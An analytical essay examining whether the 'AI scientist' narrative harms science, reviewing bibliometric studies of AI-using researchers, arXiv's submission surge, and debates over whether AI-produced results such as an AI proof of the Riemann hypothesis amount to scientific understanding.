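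The critics are right only if the narrative changes what funders and scientists do, the change makes science worse, and the damage exceeds any good the narrative does. Most of the studies they cite measure what happens when scientists use AI tools, which people can do without believing in AI scientists, and none measures the effect of the narrative itself.

### What AI users publish and study

The largest of these studies is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025.

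| Result | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|
| AI users publish 3.02 times as many papers a year and get 4.84 times as many citations | Scientists who have published papers that use AI, and scientists who have not |
| AI users lead a project 1.37 years sooner | The expected time before a junior scientist first appears as a paper's last author (7.33 and 8.70 years) |
| AI research covers a 4.63% smaller range of topics | Random samples of 1,000 papers that use AI and 1,000 that do not |
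| AI research produces 22% less engagement | How often papers that cite the same work also cite one another |

Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Its examples of AI research came from AI journals and conferences, and its counter-examples were a random 1% of the other papers. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers as a test, and the model's F1 score was 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model caught. One of the model's mistakes was a geoscience paper that contained the words "representing" and "deep".

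Accuracy may be lower across all 41 million papers than on the test set. A random set of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten that used AI, too few for a reliable score, so the test set probably had a much higher share of AI papers. Because so few of the 41 million papers used AI, false positives would make up a larger share of those labeled as using it.

The model also classified papers as using AI in an odd way. One of the most common methods in the papers it flagged is principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901 that summarises many variables in a few. But the model would miss a chemist who gets a chatbot to write some code, because chemists seldom mention that in the abstract. The study is therefore mainly about scientists who analysed data with machine learning, many of them long before Sakana AI existed.

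The productivity figures may partly reflect how the researchers sorted people into groups. If AI had no effect on productivity and appeared at random in 0.75% of papers, a scientist with two papers would have a 1.5% chance of counting as an AI user, while one with 50 papers would have a 31% chance. Prolific scientists would therefore be overrepresented in the AI group. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but such scientists can still publish at very different rates later. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* includes the same caveat.

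### The narrowing of topics

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues gave each paper an embedding of 768 numbers, much as Bisht and colleagues did for hypotheses. They then calculated

extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the 1,000 papers in a sample. The extent is thus the distance from the centre to the most distant paper. They repeated this 1,000 times in each field for AI papers and for other papers, and the typical result was 4.63% smaller for AI.

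This means that the furthest outlier among AI papers is usually a little closer to the centre, not that scientists have given up one topic in 20. AI papers also bunched together on another measure, which depends on how evenly the papers are spread, so the pattern is probably real. But the comparison is between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI. Papers that share a tool tend to resemble one another, so a sample of papers that all used electron microscopes would probably cover less ground too.

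Also, only about seven or eight of every 1,000 papers in the study are AI papers. The 4.63% figure does not show whether researchers abandoned other topics for ones that suit AI, which would make science as a whole narrower. Bisht and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they conclude from these figures that hard problems with little data "go untouched".

The 22% figure sounds as if scientists are talking to each other less, but it is about citations. If n papers cite the same work, and they cite one another k times, then

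engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Twenty papers make 190 possible pairs. If one paper cites the other in 19 of those pairs, engagement is 10%, and a 22% reduction would bring it to 7.8%. Hao and colleagues see lower engagement as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's results. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* also emphasises this interpretation.

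A more innocent explanation is that AlphaFold attracts citations from specialists in unrelated diseases, who have no reason to cite one another. One of the study's results fits this, since the papers that cite an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those that cite other work. Hao and colleagues also report that the closest pairs of papers that don't cite each other are much more alike than the closest pairs that do, which suggests duplicated work. But they sampled about ten times as many non-citing pairs, and a larger sample will contain closer pairs by chance.

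The study's closest test of the critics' claim is its analysis of what draws AI users to certain topics. The availability of data seemed to matter a lot, while funding priority was almost unrelated. If hype steered researchers through their funders, AI papers should have followed the funding. This counts only slightly against the critics, because most of the study's data predate most of the hype.

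The results on careers are more worrying. AI papers have an average of 1.99 junior scientists on their teams, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The gap for senior scientists is much smaller, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. Junior scientists who use AI become leaders sooner, but this may be partly because each paper has one last author, so each member of a smaller team is more likely to be it. If AI is replacing junior researchers, science could run short of people able to judge its results, as Hosseini and colleagues fear. But AI could cause that shortage even without the "AI scientist" narrative.

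Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, found a more favourable pattern in 1.1 million papers. They scored a paper as novel if it cited an unusual combination of journals, then combined this score with the number of citations it received. AI papers were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth on the combined measure. The advantage was only about five points when novelty was measured by whether a paper introduced a phrase that others later reused.

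The journal measure makes AI papers look more original than they are. A biologist who uses a neural network will probably cite machine-learning conferences as well as biology journals, which looks unusual even if the biology is routine. Among AI papers, those that only applied existing tools scored highest on this measure and lowest on new phrases. Still, the two studies can both be right, because thousands of papers can each combine ideas in an unusual way and all be about the same few topics.

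Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) but tended to be less distinctive. This might push science towards safer projects, though again the cause would be the use of AI, not beliefs about its future.

### More papers, and the people who have to read them

AI could help every individual scientist and still slow science down. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, start from what they call the "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. They cite several pieces of evidence:

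- Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s judged the older ones to be about as important as the newer ones.
- In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the figure was 50%.
- The number of highly "disruptive" papers, which later researchers cite without citing the work that came before, has stayed roughly constant while the total has soared.

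They admit that each measure has flaws. Nobel committees may have a longer queue of worthy discoveries, and one measure does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

They attribute this to scientists' limited time to read. When a field publishes twice as many papers, its members rely more on work that is already famous, and new ideas are more likely to go unnoticed. Universities also reward people for the number of papers they publish, which encourages safe projects. If this is right, software that makes papers easier to write will make these problems worse. Kapoor and Narayanan compare such software to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a toll booth. They cite a review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID, none of which produced a clinically useful tool.

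This mechanism is plausible, but the slowdown began long before modern AI, and the essay does not measure AI's effect on it. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the simpler explanation that the easy discoveries have run out, because new tools keep opening up new fields. If the easy discoveries have even partly run out, overproduction causes less of the problem than they think. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that the essay is about the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders it responds to were talking about future AI. This year's mathematical proofs strengthen that objection, because more output does less harm when it is easy to check.

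Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year for the first eight years, then 40% a year for the next two. Those from September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 per 100 submissions.

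On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, calling this a stopgap while it works out how to deal with AI tools. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Adjusted for October's extra day, they rose only about 1% from September, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the rise a little, but one month is too short to tell. Many submitters were probably under the limit anyway, and co-authors can take turns submitting.

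Avasthi (2026), a biologist, objects that the cap ties the pace of science to moderators' time rather than to the amount of science people do. Even rejected papers count towards the limit. People with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions. The complaint is fair coming from a productive researcher with good results, but moderators cannot easily tell such a person from someone who posts a weak paper every week, so arXiv resorted to a crude rule.

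The surge clearly takes up people's time, but it is much harder to show that the AI scientist narrative caused it. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, so part of the increase comes from people studying AI. People who need more publications for a job or promotion also have a good reason to write them with AI, whether or not they expect AI to replace scientists.

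### Data, contests and laboratories

Channing and Ghosh are more specific about where they think the money should go. Their main examples are the Protein Data Bank and the CASP contests, and AlphaFold built on decades of work on both. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started CASP in 1994. Groups predict protein structures before anyone publishes the measured ones, so nobody can adjust a method to fit the answers. AlphaFold's breakthrough came at the 14th contest, in 2020. Many other groups entered with access to the same public data, so the model mattered too.

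Most fields have nothing like the Protein Data Bank. People spent 329.5 hours over six months harmonising nine cancer-data files, and found only 41 fields that appeared in at least three of them. That is about eight weeks of full-time work, and Channing and Ghosh say every new project has to repeat it. AI agents may soon do much of it, since matching column names is routine, but someone who knows the hospitals will still have to say whether two of them meant the same thing by "tumour stage".

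Laboratory work is harder to speed up. The blogger seongokryu, in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, writes the productivity of science as a product of four stages,

ω = α × β × γ × δ

and concludes that the weakest stage limits the whole. The formula does not actually imply this. If AI makes one factor ten times larger, the product is ten times larger too, however small the other factors are. Adding up the time each stage takes is a better way to see the bottleneck. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with three to find a promising molecule and nine to test it in cells, animals and patients. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, the total falls to 9.3 years. Even an instant search would save only a quarter of the time.

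This calculation leaves out a possibly larger gain from using AI to choose which drugs to test. Most drugs that enter trials fail. If one in ten succeeds now, and better predictions raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many working drugs, even if each trial took just as long.

The narrative would be to blame for the bottlenecks if it took money away from fixing them or discouraged people from trying, but none of this shows that it did. CASP, which the NIH funded from 1994 to 2025, looks like a possible case, and Channing and Ghosh mention its recent funding problems. But they do not attribute these to enthusiasm for AI, and the wider cuts to US science funding that Kapoor and Narayanan mention are a more obvious cause. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the narrative could make such cuts easier to accept, since a government that expects AI to replace much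 of the scientific workforce may see less need to pay for one. They give no example of a government that cut a budget for this reason.

### What the story brings in

An ambitious story can also attract money that science would not otherwise get. Investors who put billions into AI companies would probably not have paid for a protein archive. Anthropic, for example, paid for the laboratory tests of Claude's protein designs. Enthusiasm for AI in general also attracts money for training. Channing and Ghosh praise a Schmidt Sciences programme that supports about 160 postdoctoral researchers a year at nine universities. Each researcher has one mentor in science and another in AI.

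Public money spent on autonomous AI researchers is more likely than private money to come out of other scientists' grants, because agencies have limited budgets. Bisht and colleagues name the US Department of Energy and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency among the funders of this work. The critics' claim about money is therefore most plausible for government programmes, and it would be easier to judge if these agencies published the proposals they turned down.

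The narrowing of topics may also be temporary, or even useful. Researchers with a new instrument start where it works best, and AI works best where there is plenty of data. Hao and colleagues accept that several groups working on the same problem can replicate each other's results and reach practical solutions sooner. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) also notes that the narrowing need not be bad. But a preliminary analysis of papers since 2023 found much the same patterns, so they have not faded yet. Hao and colleagues want AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data, which would address the cause they found.

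Blekhman compares the promises about AI to those about earlier technologies, which did not raise productivity as their champions predicted. The comparison only partly supports the critics. Economists in the 1980s puzzled over why computers had not made businesses more productive, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising how they worked. If science follows that pattern, the gains will come late and will depend on the changes to data and institutions that Channing and Ghosh want.

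Advocates often overstate the gains. Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis's description of AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure counts about five years of a student's work for each of 200 million structures, but nobody would have paid students to measure most of those proteins. A better estimate would count the structures that biologists have used and the time each one saved them.

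The best-known study of the gains from AI turned out to be unusable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the best scientists gained most. Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers reported it widely. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

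The withdrawn paper described the kind of experiment this subject needs, which helps explain why people wanted to believe it. A random rollout would have separated the effect of the tool from the talent of the people who choose to use it, which Hao and colleagues could not do. But the company was anonymous and its data were private, so readers could not check whether the experiment had happened. The withdrawal leaves the question of whether AI helps materials scientists where it was before the paper appeared, and the 44% figure is not reliable evidence.

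### A study that could test the claim

Researchers could test whether the story changes decisions with a fairly simple experiment. They would recruit people who review grant applications and ask each to divide the same budget among the same proposals. Some proposals would build datasets, some would expand laboratories and some would develop autonomous agents. Before deciding, each reviewer would read one of three briefings, chosen at random:

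1. A forecast that AI scientists will soon make discoveries without people.
2. An account of AI as a co-pilot, with the same facts about current systems.
3. A briefing of similar length that does not mention AI.

If reviewers who read the forecast gave a smaller share of the budget to datasets and laboratories than those who read about co-pilots, the narrative itself would be changing their behaviour. Comparing both with the third group would show how much of the shift came from interest in AI of any kind. If reviewers normally give 30% of the budget to data, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the experiment would need about 140 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. A similar experiment could ask young scientists which jobs they would apply for.

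People give away hypothetical money more easily than real money, so a funder would have to repeat the test with a real budget. It could, for example, run two small programmes with equal budgets, one advertised as a search for AI scientists and the other as a search for better tools and data, and assign reviewers to them at random. It could then follow the projects for five or ten years and compare how many of their results other laboratories had confirmed, how many people had reused their data, and how many junior researchers they had trained.

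That would test whether the change in behaviour makes science worse, but it would not fully compare harm and gain, because a funder's experiment holds the total budget fixed and one of the best arguments for the ambitious story is that it increases the total. Researchers could check this by tracking whether new money entered the fields covered by announcements such as Sakana's in August 2024, compared with similar fields that got no such attention. They would also have to trace where the money came from. A rise in AI funding that matched a fall in the same agency's other grants would support the critics, while new private investment would support their opponents.

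## What counts as scientific understanding

Experiments on funding could show whether the AI scientist narrative moves money away from better projects, but they could not settle another of Channing and Ghosh's original complaints, that the narrative leaves out human understanding. If an AI produces a correct answer that nobody can explain, some researchers would call it a scientific achievement and others only a partial one. Researchers also disagree about whether a machine could understand the answer itself.

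In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They think it would transform technology but would not satisfy scientists, who would want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

### Seeing what follows from a theory

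Philosophers have not always taken that dissatisfaction seriously. Carl Hempel, who did much to define scientific explanation, thought understanding was a psychological by-product of science and of no interest to philosophy. Others tried to say what understanding consists of. Lord Kelvin thought physicists understood something if they could make a mechanical model of it. Erwin Schrödinger wanted theories that people could picture, and some later philosophers looked for theories that unify many facts.

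The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks treat models, pictures and unification as tools, and define understanding by what the tools let a scientist do. Krenn and colleagues summarise their account in two criteria:

1. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it.
2. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without doing exact calculations.

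Gas pressure is an easy example. The BACON programs could find Boyle's law in a table of measurements. A student who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see why the law holds. In half the space, the molecules hit the walls twice as often, so the pressure doubles. The student can also see, without arithmetic, something Boyle's law doesn't cover, which is that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

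De Regt's account treats understanding as an ability, so other people can test for it. It also makes understanding relative, since a theory can be intelligible to one generation of physicists and unintelligible to another. The phrase "without exact calculations" is harder to apply to machines. People need shortcuts because they calculate slowly. A machine that could calculate every consequence of a theory would not need them, so by this definition it might fail to understand a theory that it applied perfectly. A defender of de Regt could reply that no such machine exists, because no computer can do exact calculations for even a modest-sized molecule.

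### Instrument, muse or colleague

Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them to understand something new, and sorted the answers into three roles.

| Role | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational microscope | Shows people something that no experiment can yet show | Simulations of the coronavirus spike protein revealed new functions of the sugars that coat it |
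| Source of inspiration | Turns up a surprise, which people then explain | A search for forms of ammonia (NH₃) at high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ |
| Agent of understanding | Grasps the explanation and applies it elsewhere | None found |

In the ammonia case, the researchers recognised a familiar process from acid chemistry, in which molecules split into charged parts. This counts as understanding in de Regt's sense because chemists can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without running the simulation. AlphaFold did not qualify in 2022 because it gave biologists structures but no principle they could use elsewhere, though Krenn and colleagues expected that people might extract one. Anthropic's ART repeats would count as a source of inspiration, since they have not yet been explained.

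Krenn and colleagues propose a test for the third role, modelled on the Turing test. A teacher, either human or machine, explains a scientific theory and its consequences to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across a range of contexts, the teacher has understanding.

Questioning the teacher as well as the student matters because a textbook can convey understanding without having any. The test is still too easy if the theory is old, since a language model that has read thousands of explanations of relativity could probably pass the test on relativity. Krenn and colleagues want understanding that is new to a field, so the machine would have to teach a theory it had worked out itself.

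Passing the test is meant to be enough to show understanding, but failing it proves little, because a machine might grasp something that no human student could follow. Krenn and colleagues believe that teaching should always be possible, even when the machine is far ahead, but they give no argument for this. They also leave aside whether the machine has any inner experience of grasping an idea, which we can't observe in other people either and don't require physics students to prove.

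### A network that predicted orbits

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and cannonballs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network that can predict planets' positions has also learned Newton's law.

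Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had never seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

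Good predictions do not reveal how a network makes them. Vafa and colleagues therefore studied how it generalises from a few examples, using a method they call an inductive bias probe:

1. They listed what determines an orbit in Newton's physics, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They call this the state.
2. They made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the value to predict was a different simple quantity calculated from the state.
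3. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and recorded its predictions for new orbits.
4. They compared these predictions across the copies. A network that relied on the state would treat two orbits with similar states alike, whichever quantity it was learning.

The network did not do this. It gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

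The researchers also trained it to predict the force of gravity, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. On five samples it returned five different formulas, all nonsense. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), leaves out the distance altogether. When a much simpler method received the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

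The experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows that the network had not learned Newton's law. They also conclude that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but they may be reading too much into the formulas. A program searching for a pattern in poor predictions will usually return an odd formula, and a different one each time.

They found a similar gap with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. But when the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong, though it allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network had learned enough about the board to propose legal moves, but networks that did worse on the probe also tended to do worse on new tasks about the board.

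These results are about fairly small networks with narrow training. The orbit model had 109 million parameters and was trained only on coordinates. Large language models can recite Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would use it when nobody mentioned it. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without any hint that these numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Within one solar system the masses do not change, so the force is a constant divided by r², and ten examples are plenty to work that out. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and the models date from mid-2025.

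### Two ways to get the orbit right

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the orbit model had failed more because of its design than because of any general limit on neural networks. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each bin. The network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Without reliable distances, it could not have worked out a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues fed in ordinary numbers instead and added random noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up.

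Their network then predicted orbits well, but it still did not represent forces precisely until they restricted how many past positions it could see. In Newton's physics, two positions are enough to get the next one:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet's acceleration depends only on its current position. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of visible positions, then checked whether they could read forces or the ellipse's dimensions from the values inside each network.

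| Past positions the network could see | How well its internal numbers gave the forces (R²) | How well they gave the ellipse (R²) | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

The network that used Kepler's approach made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less affected by noise than a calculation based on two. Choosing by score would therefore have favored the network without the mechanism. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They also speculate, but did not test, that only a system with the mechanism can handle situations unlike its training data. For example, an ellipse no longer describes a spacecraft's path once it fires its engines, whereas Newton's laws still apply.

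Liu and colleagues' result is encouraging for AI scientists because a general-purpose network can represent forces after fairly simple changes. But they chose a window of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law. Someone studying a system whose law is unknown would not know which restriction to impose, which is why Krenn and colleagues give little weight to rediscoveries. Liu and colleagues also had to know what to look for inside the network. Vafa and colleagues warn that a network may not use the information a researcher can read from its internal numbers. Neither paper reports running Vafa and colleagues' probe on the improved network.

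### Three illusions

Scientists can also be wrong about what they understand. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024) that AI tools make this more likely, and they describe three such illusions.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Waytz, 2017) gives the example of a refrigerator, which most people say they understand until somebody asks them to explain step by step how it works. In science, a researcher might build a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and conclude that the model's structure shows how the phenomenon works. Kepler's ellipses and the orbit network show that this conclusion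 can be wrong.

Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers across a field think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. Messeri and Crockett give an example from before the AI boom. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers asked people about their behaviour more often and observed it less, because questionnaires are easy to put online. The battery chemists Bisht and colleagues describe, who are drawn to conductivity, could develop the same illusion.

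The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it can represent all of them. Some researchers have proposed using language models to replace human participants in psychology experiments, arguing that the models have absorbed a vast range of human experience. But a model reflects the people who wrote its training text and the company that adjusted its answers, so a psychologist who surveys 1,000 simulated people may be surveying one model 1,000 times.

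These warnings are plausible, but the essay offers little direct evidence about scientists. It cites experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew themselves, and students did the same after answering test questions with AI. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that the illusion of explanatory depth is not unique to AI. A philosophy chapter, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, argues without reference to AI that scientists are prone to it. If scientists were already overestimating their understanding, the relevant question is how much worse AI makes the problem, which nobody has measured.

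Critics can also set too strict a standard for real understanding. Yu (2026) replies to a paper by Shiffrin and others, which argues that scientists' understanding is often illusory. Yu agrees that scientists sometimes mistake successful prediction for explanation, but objects to treating knowledge of causes as the only kind of understanding. A biologist who knows why monarch butterflies need to migrate understands something about them, even without knowing how they find their way.

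### Answers that no one person can follow

Some researchers think that relying on results nobody fully understands is nothing new. Jimenez and colleagues group AI with instruments such as the telescope and the microscope, which extended what people could perceive without replacing them. Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter before anyone had a satisfactory theory of lenses. In mathematics, the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check every result they use. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, points to the Human Genome Project and to ATLAS, a particle physics experiment with thousands of authors.

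No physicist understands every part of the ATLAS detector, but somebody understands each part, and a colleague can ask them. Messeri and Crockett call this a community of knowledge. For some AI results, however, there may be nobody to ask except the AI. In that case, the value of the result depends partly on how well the AI can explain it, which is close to what Krenn and colleagues' test measures.

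Prediction and control are also worth having on their own. A patient wants a drug that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. Krenn and colleagues accept this more readily than some critics of AI. They list prediction, description and explanation as aims of science alongside understanding, and agree that a machine could discover the world's best battery material without anybody understanding it. They would call that a discovery and a revolution in technology, but they also want scientists to understand why the material works.

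The usual reply is that explanations are useful too, because they help people predict where a method will fail. Eulig's agents, for example, had their explanation backwards, and someone who understood the light pattern would have expected their measure to fail at a greater distance. On this view, understanding is a means to better predictions, so an advocate of AI can answer that testing at more distances would also have revealed the failure. That is often true when tests are quick, but when a test takes years, a correct explanation may be the only practical way to decide what to try next.

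Jimenez and colleagues make the bolder claim that discovery may no longer require understanding. In the past, they write, philosophers could treat the two as a single human practice because people had to understand in order to discover. If machines make discoveries, somebody will have to translate them into terms that scientists can recognise and use. They think people will still be the ones to work out what a result means and why it matters.

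They also suggest that reasoning may not require an explicit internal model of the world. Inventors tried for centuries to copy the flapping of birds' wings, but succeeded with fixed wings. Similarly, perhaps a system that has learned mostly from language can do science without anything like a physicist's mental picture of a planet. Vafa and colleagues' results are some evidence against this for their own networks, but those networks learned from coordinates rather than language.

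The historical part of their claim seems wrong to me. People have often discovered things they did not understand, including the repeats that led to CRISPR. AI would only make such cases more common. Jimenez and colleagues are also less radical than their claim sounds. They say understanding nature is the central aim of science, and they worry about researchers "generating papers without understanding them". They disagree with Channing and Ghosh mainly about what to call the machine's part of the work.

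### A proof that few people have read

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best test case so far, because its correctness is not in doubt. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code and a note of a few pages, but no written proof. When the volunteers behind the Lean community blog certified the proof, they looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas".

The written version of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge thinks most of them will turn out to be unnecessary, but at its current length the proof is more than 60 times as long as Alessandro Masullo's rival draft. Mathematicians could trust the AI proof but not follow it. They could follow Masullo's draft, but they could not yet trust it because people using AI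 models had reported problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects other early reactions. Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but thought that mathematicians would not be satisfied with millions of lines of Lean and would need years to distil the ideas. Terence Tao ranked three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. Alpöge chose the two main ideas and has described how they came together, so "nobody understands it" is a slight exaggeration.

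A related case came up in September, when Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, work that Buzzard has a grant to do with people. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thought the result revealed nothing about mathematics. Number theorists had understood Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, so the Lean version gave them certainty but no new ideas. The Riemann proof presumably contains new ideas, but so far it has mostly given mathematicians certainty that the hypothesis is true.

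The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this falls short of a proof in the full sense. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, with ideas that experts can grasp, discuss and build on. They add that a proof is special because a reader can in principle check it alone, without taking anybody's word for it.

Alpöge's proof satisfies this last condition, at least in principle. A person who spent ten seconds on each line for eight hours a day would finish in about 16 years. That reader would still lack the ideas, so De Toffoli and Duede's argument depends mostly on intelligibility. They concede that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, so their ideal gives up some certainty. Calling the triumph empty also overlooks one immediate benefit. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann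 hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition, whether or not anyone understands why it is true.

Thomas Hales puts more weight on certainty. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he writes that mathematics matters most for its consistency and its reliability as a support for science and civilisation. He has reason to care about this, because referees spent years on his computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer.

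Three months before this case arose, Tao had asked what should happen in such a case. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the written version of a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, he separates finding a proof from checking it, explaining it, publishing it and integrating it into the rest of mathematics. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for the later stages, in which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) adds that proof may have become dominant because it was the only scalable way to check an intuition. If machines can now do the checking, mathematicians may come to value the intuitions more.

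AI may also help with explaining, and Tao expects it to improve. But he warns that too much polish can make a text "easy to read and hard to learn from", because readers learn from some of the difficulty in a proof. A readable explanation may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who trusts the written version because of the Lean check makes the mistake that Messeri and Crockett describe.

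Length may not be the only obstacle to understanding. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had AI models prove the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier results each proof relied on. Proofs from different AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human proofs, and this gap was more likely to appear for more complex propositions. The difference might make AI proofs harder for people to follow, but the study did not measure readers' understanding. Its findings also may not apply to much harder problems such as the Riemann hypothesis.

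Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, takes a calmer view. Mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and AI is separating the two roles. Astronomers are used to observations they can't yet explain. In Krenn and colleagues' terms, Claude would then be a very powerful instrument, and a verified theorem would be something like a new object in the sky. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics might instead be "solved", as people have said of chess. But chess players kept playing after computers beat them because they valued the game itself, and mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true have a further reason to continue.

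### Questions of fact and questions of purpose

Researchers could settle several of these disagreements. They could test whether networks that represent a mechanism work better in unfamiliar conditions than networks that only fit curves, starting with the two that Liu and colleagues built. To find out whether AI worsens the illusion of explanatory depth, they could ask scientists to rate their understanding of a result they obtained with AI, explain the result unaided, and then rate their understanding again. They could also use the Riemann proof to run a real version of Krenn and colleagues' test. Claude could try to teach the proof to number theorists, who would then try to apply its ideas to a problem it does not cover.

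Whether a correct but unexplained answer is enough depends on what one thinks science is for, and no experiment can settle that. Better predictions will not persuade anyone who accepts Channing and Ghosh's definition of discovery, which requires an explanation, and no evidence can refute a definition that requires only a true and useful result. Views can reasonably differ between fields. A cancer charity might happily pay for a drug that works for unknown reasons, while many number theorists would feel that an unexplained proof lacked the understanding they wanted.

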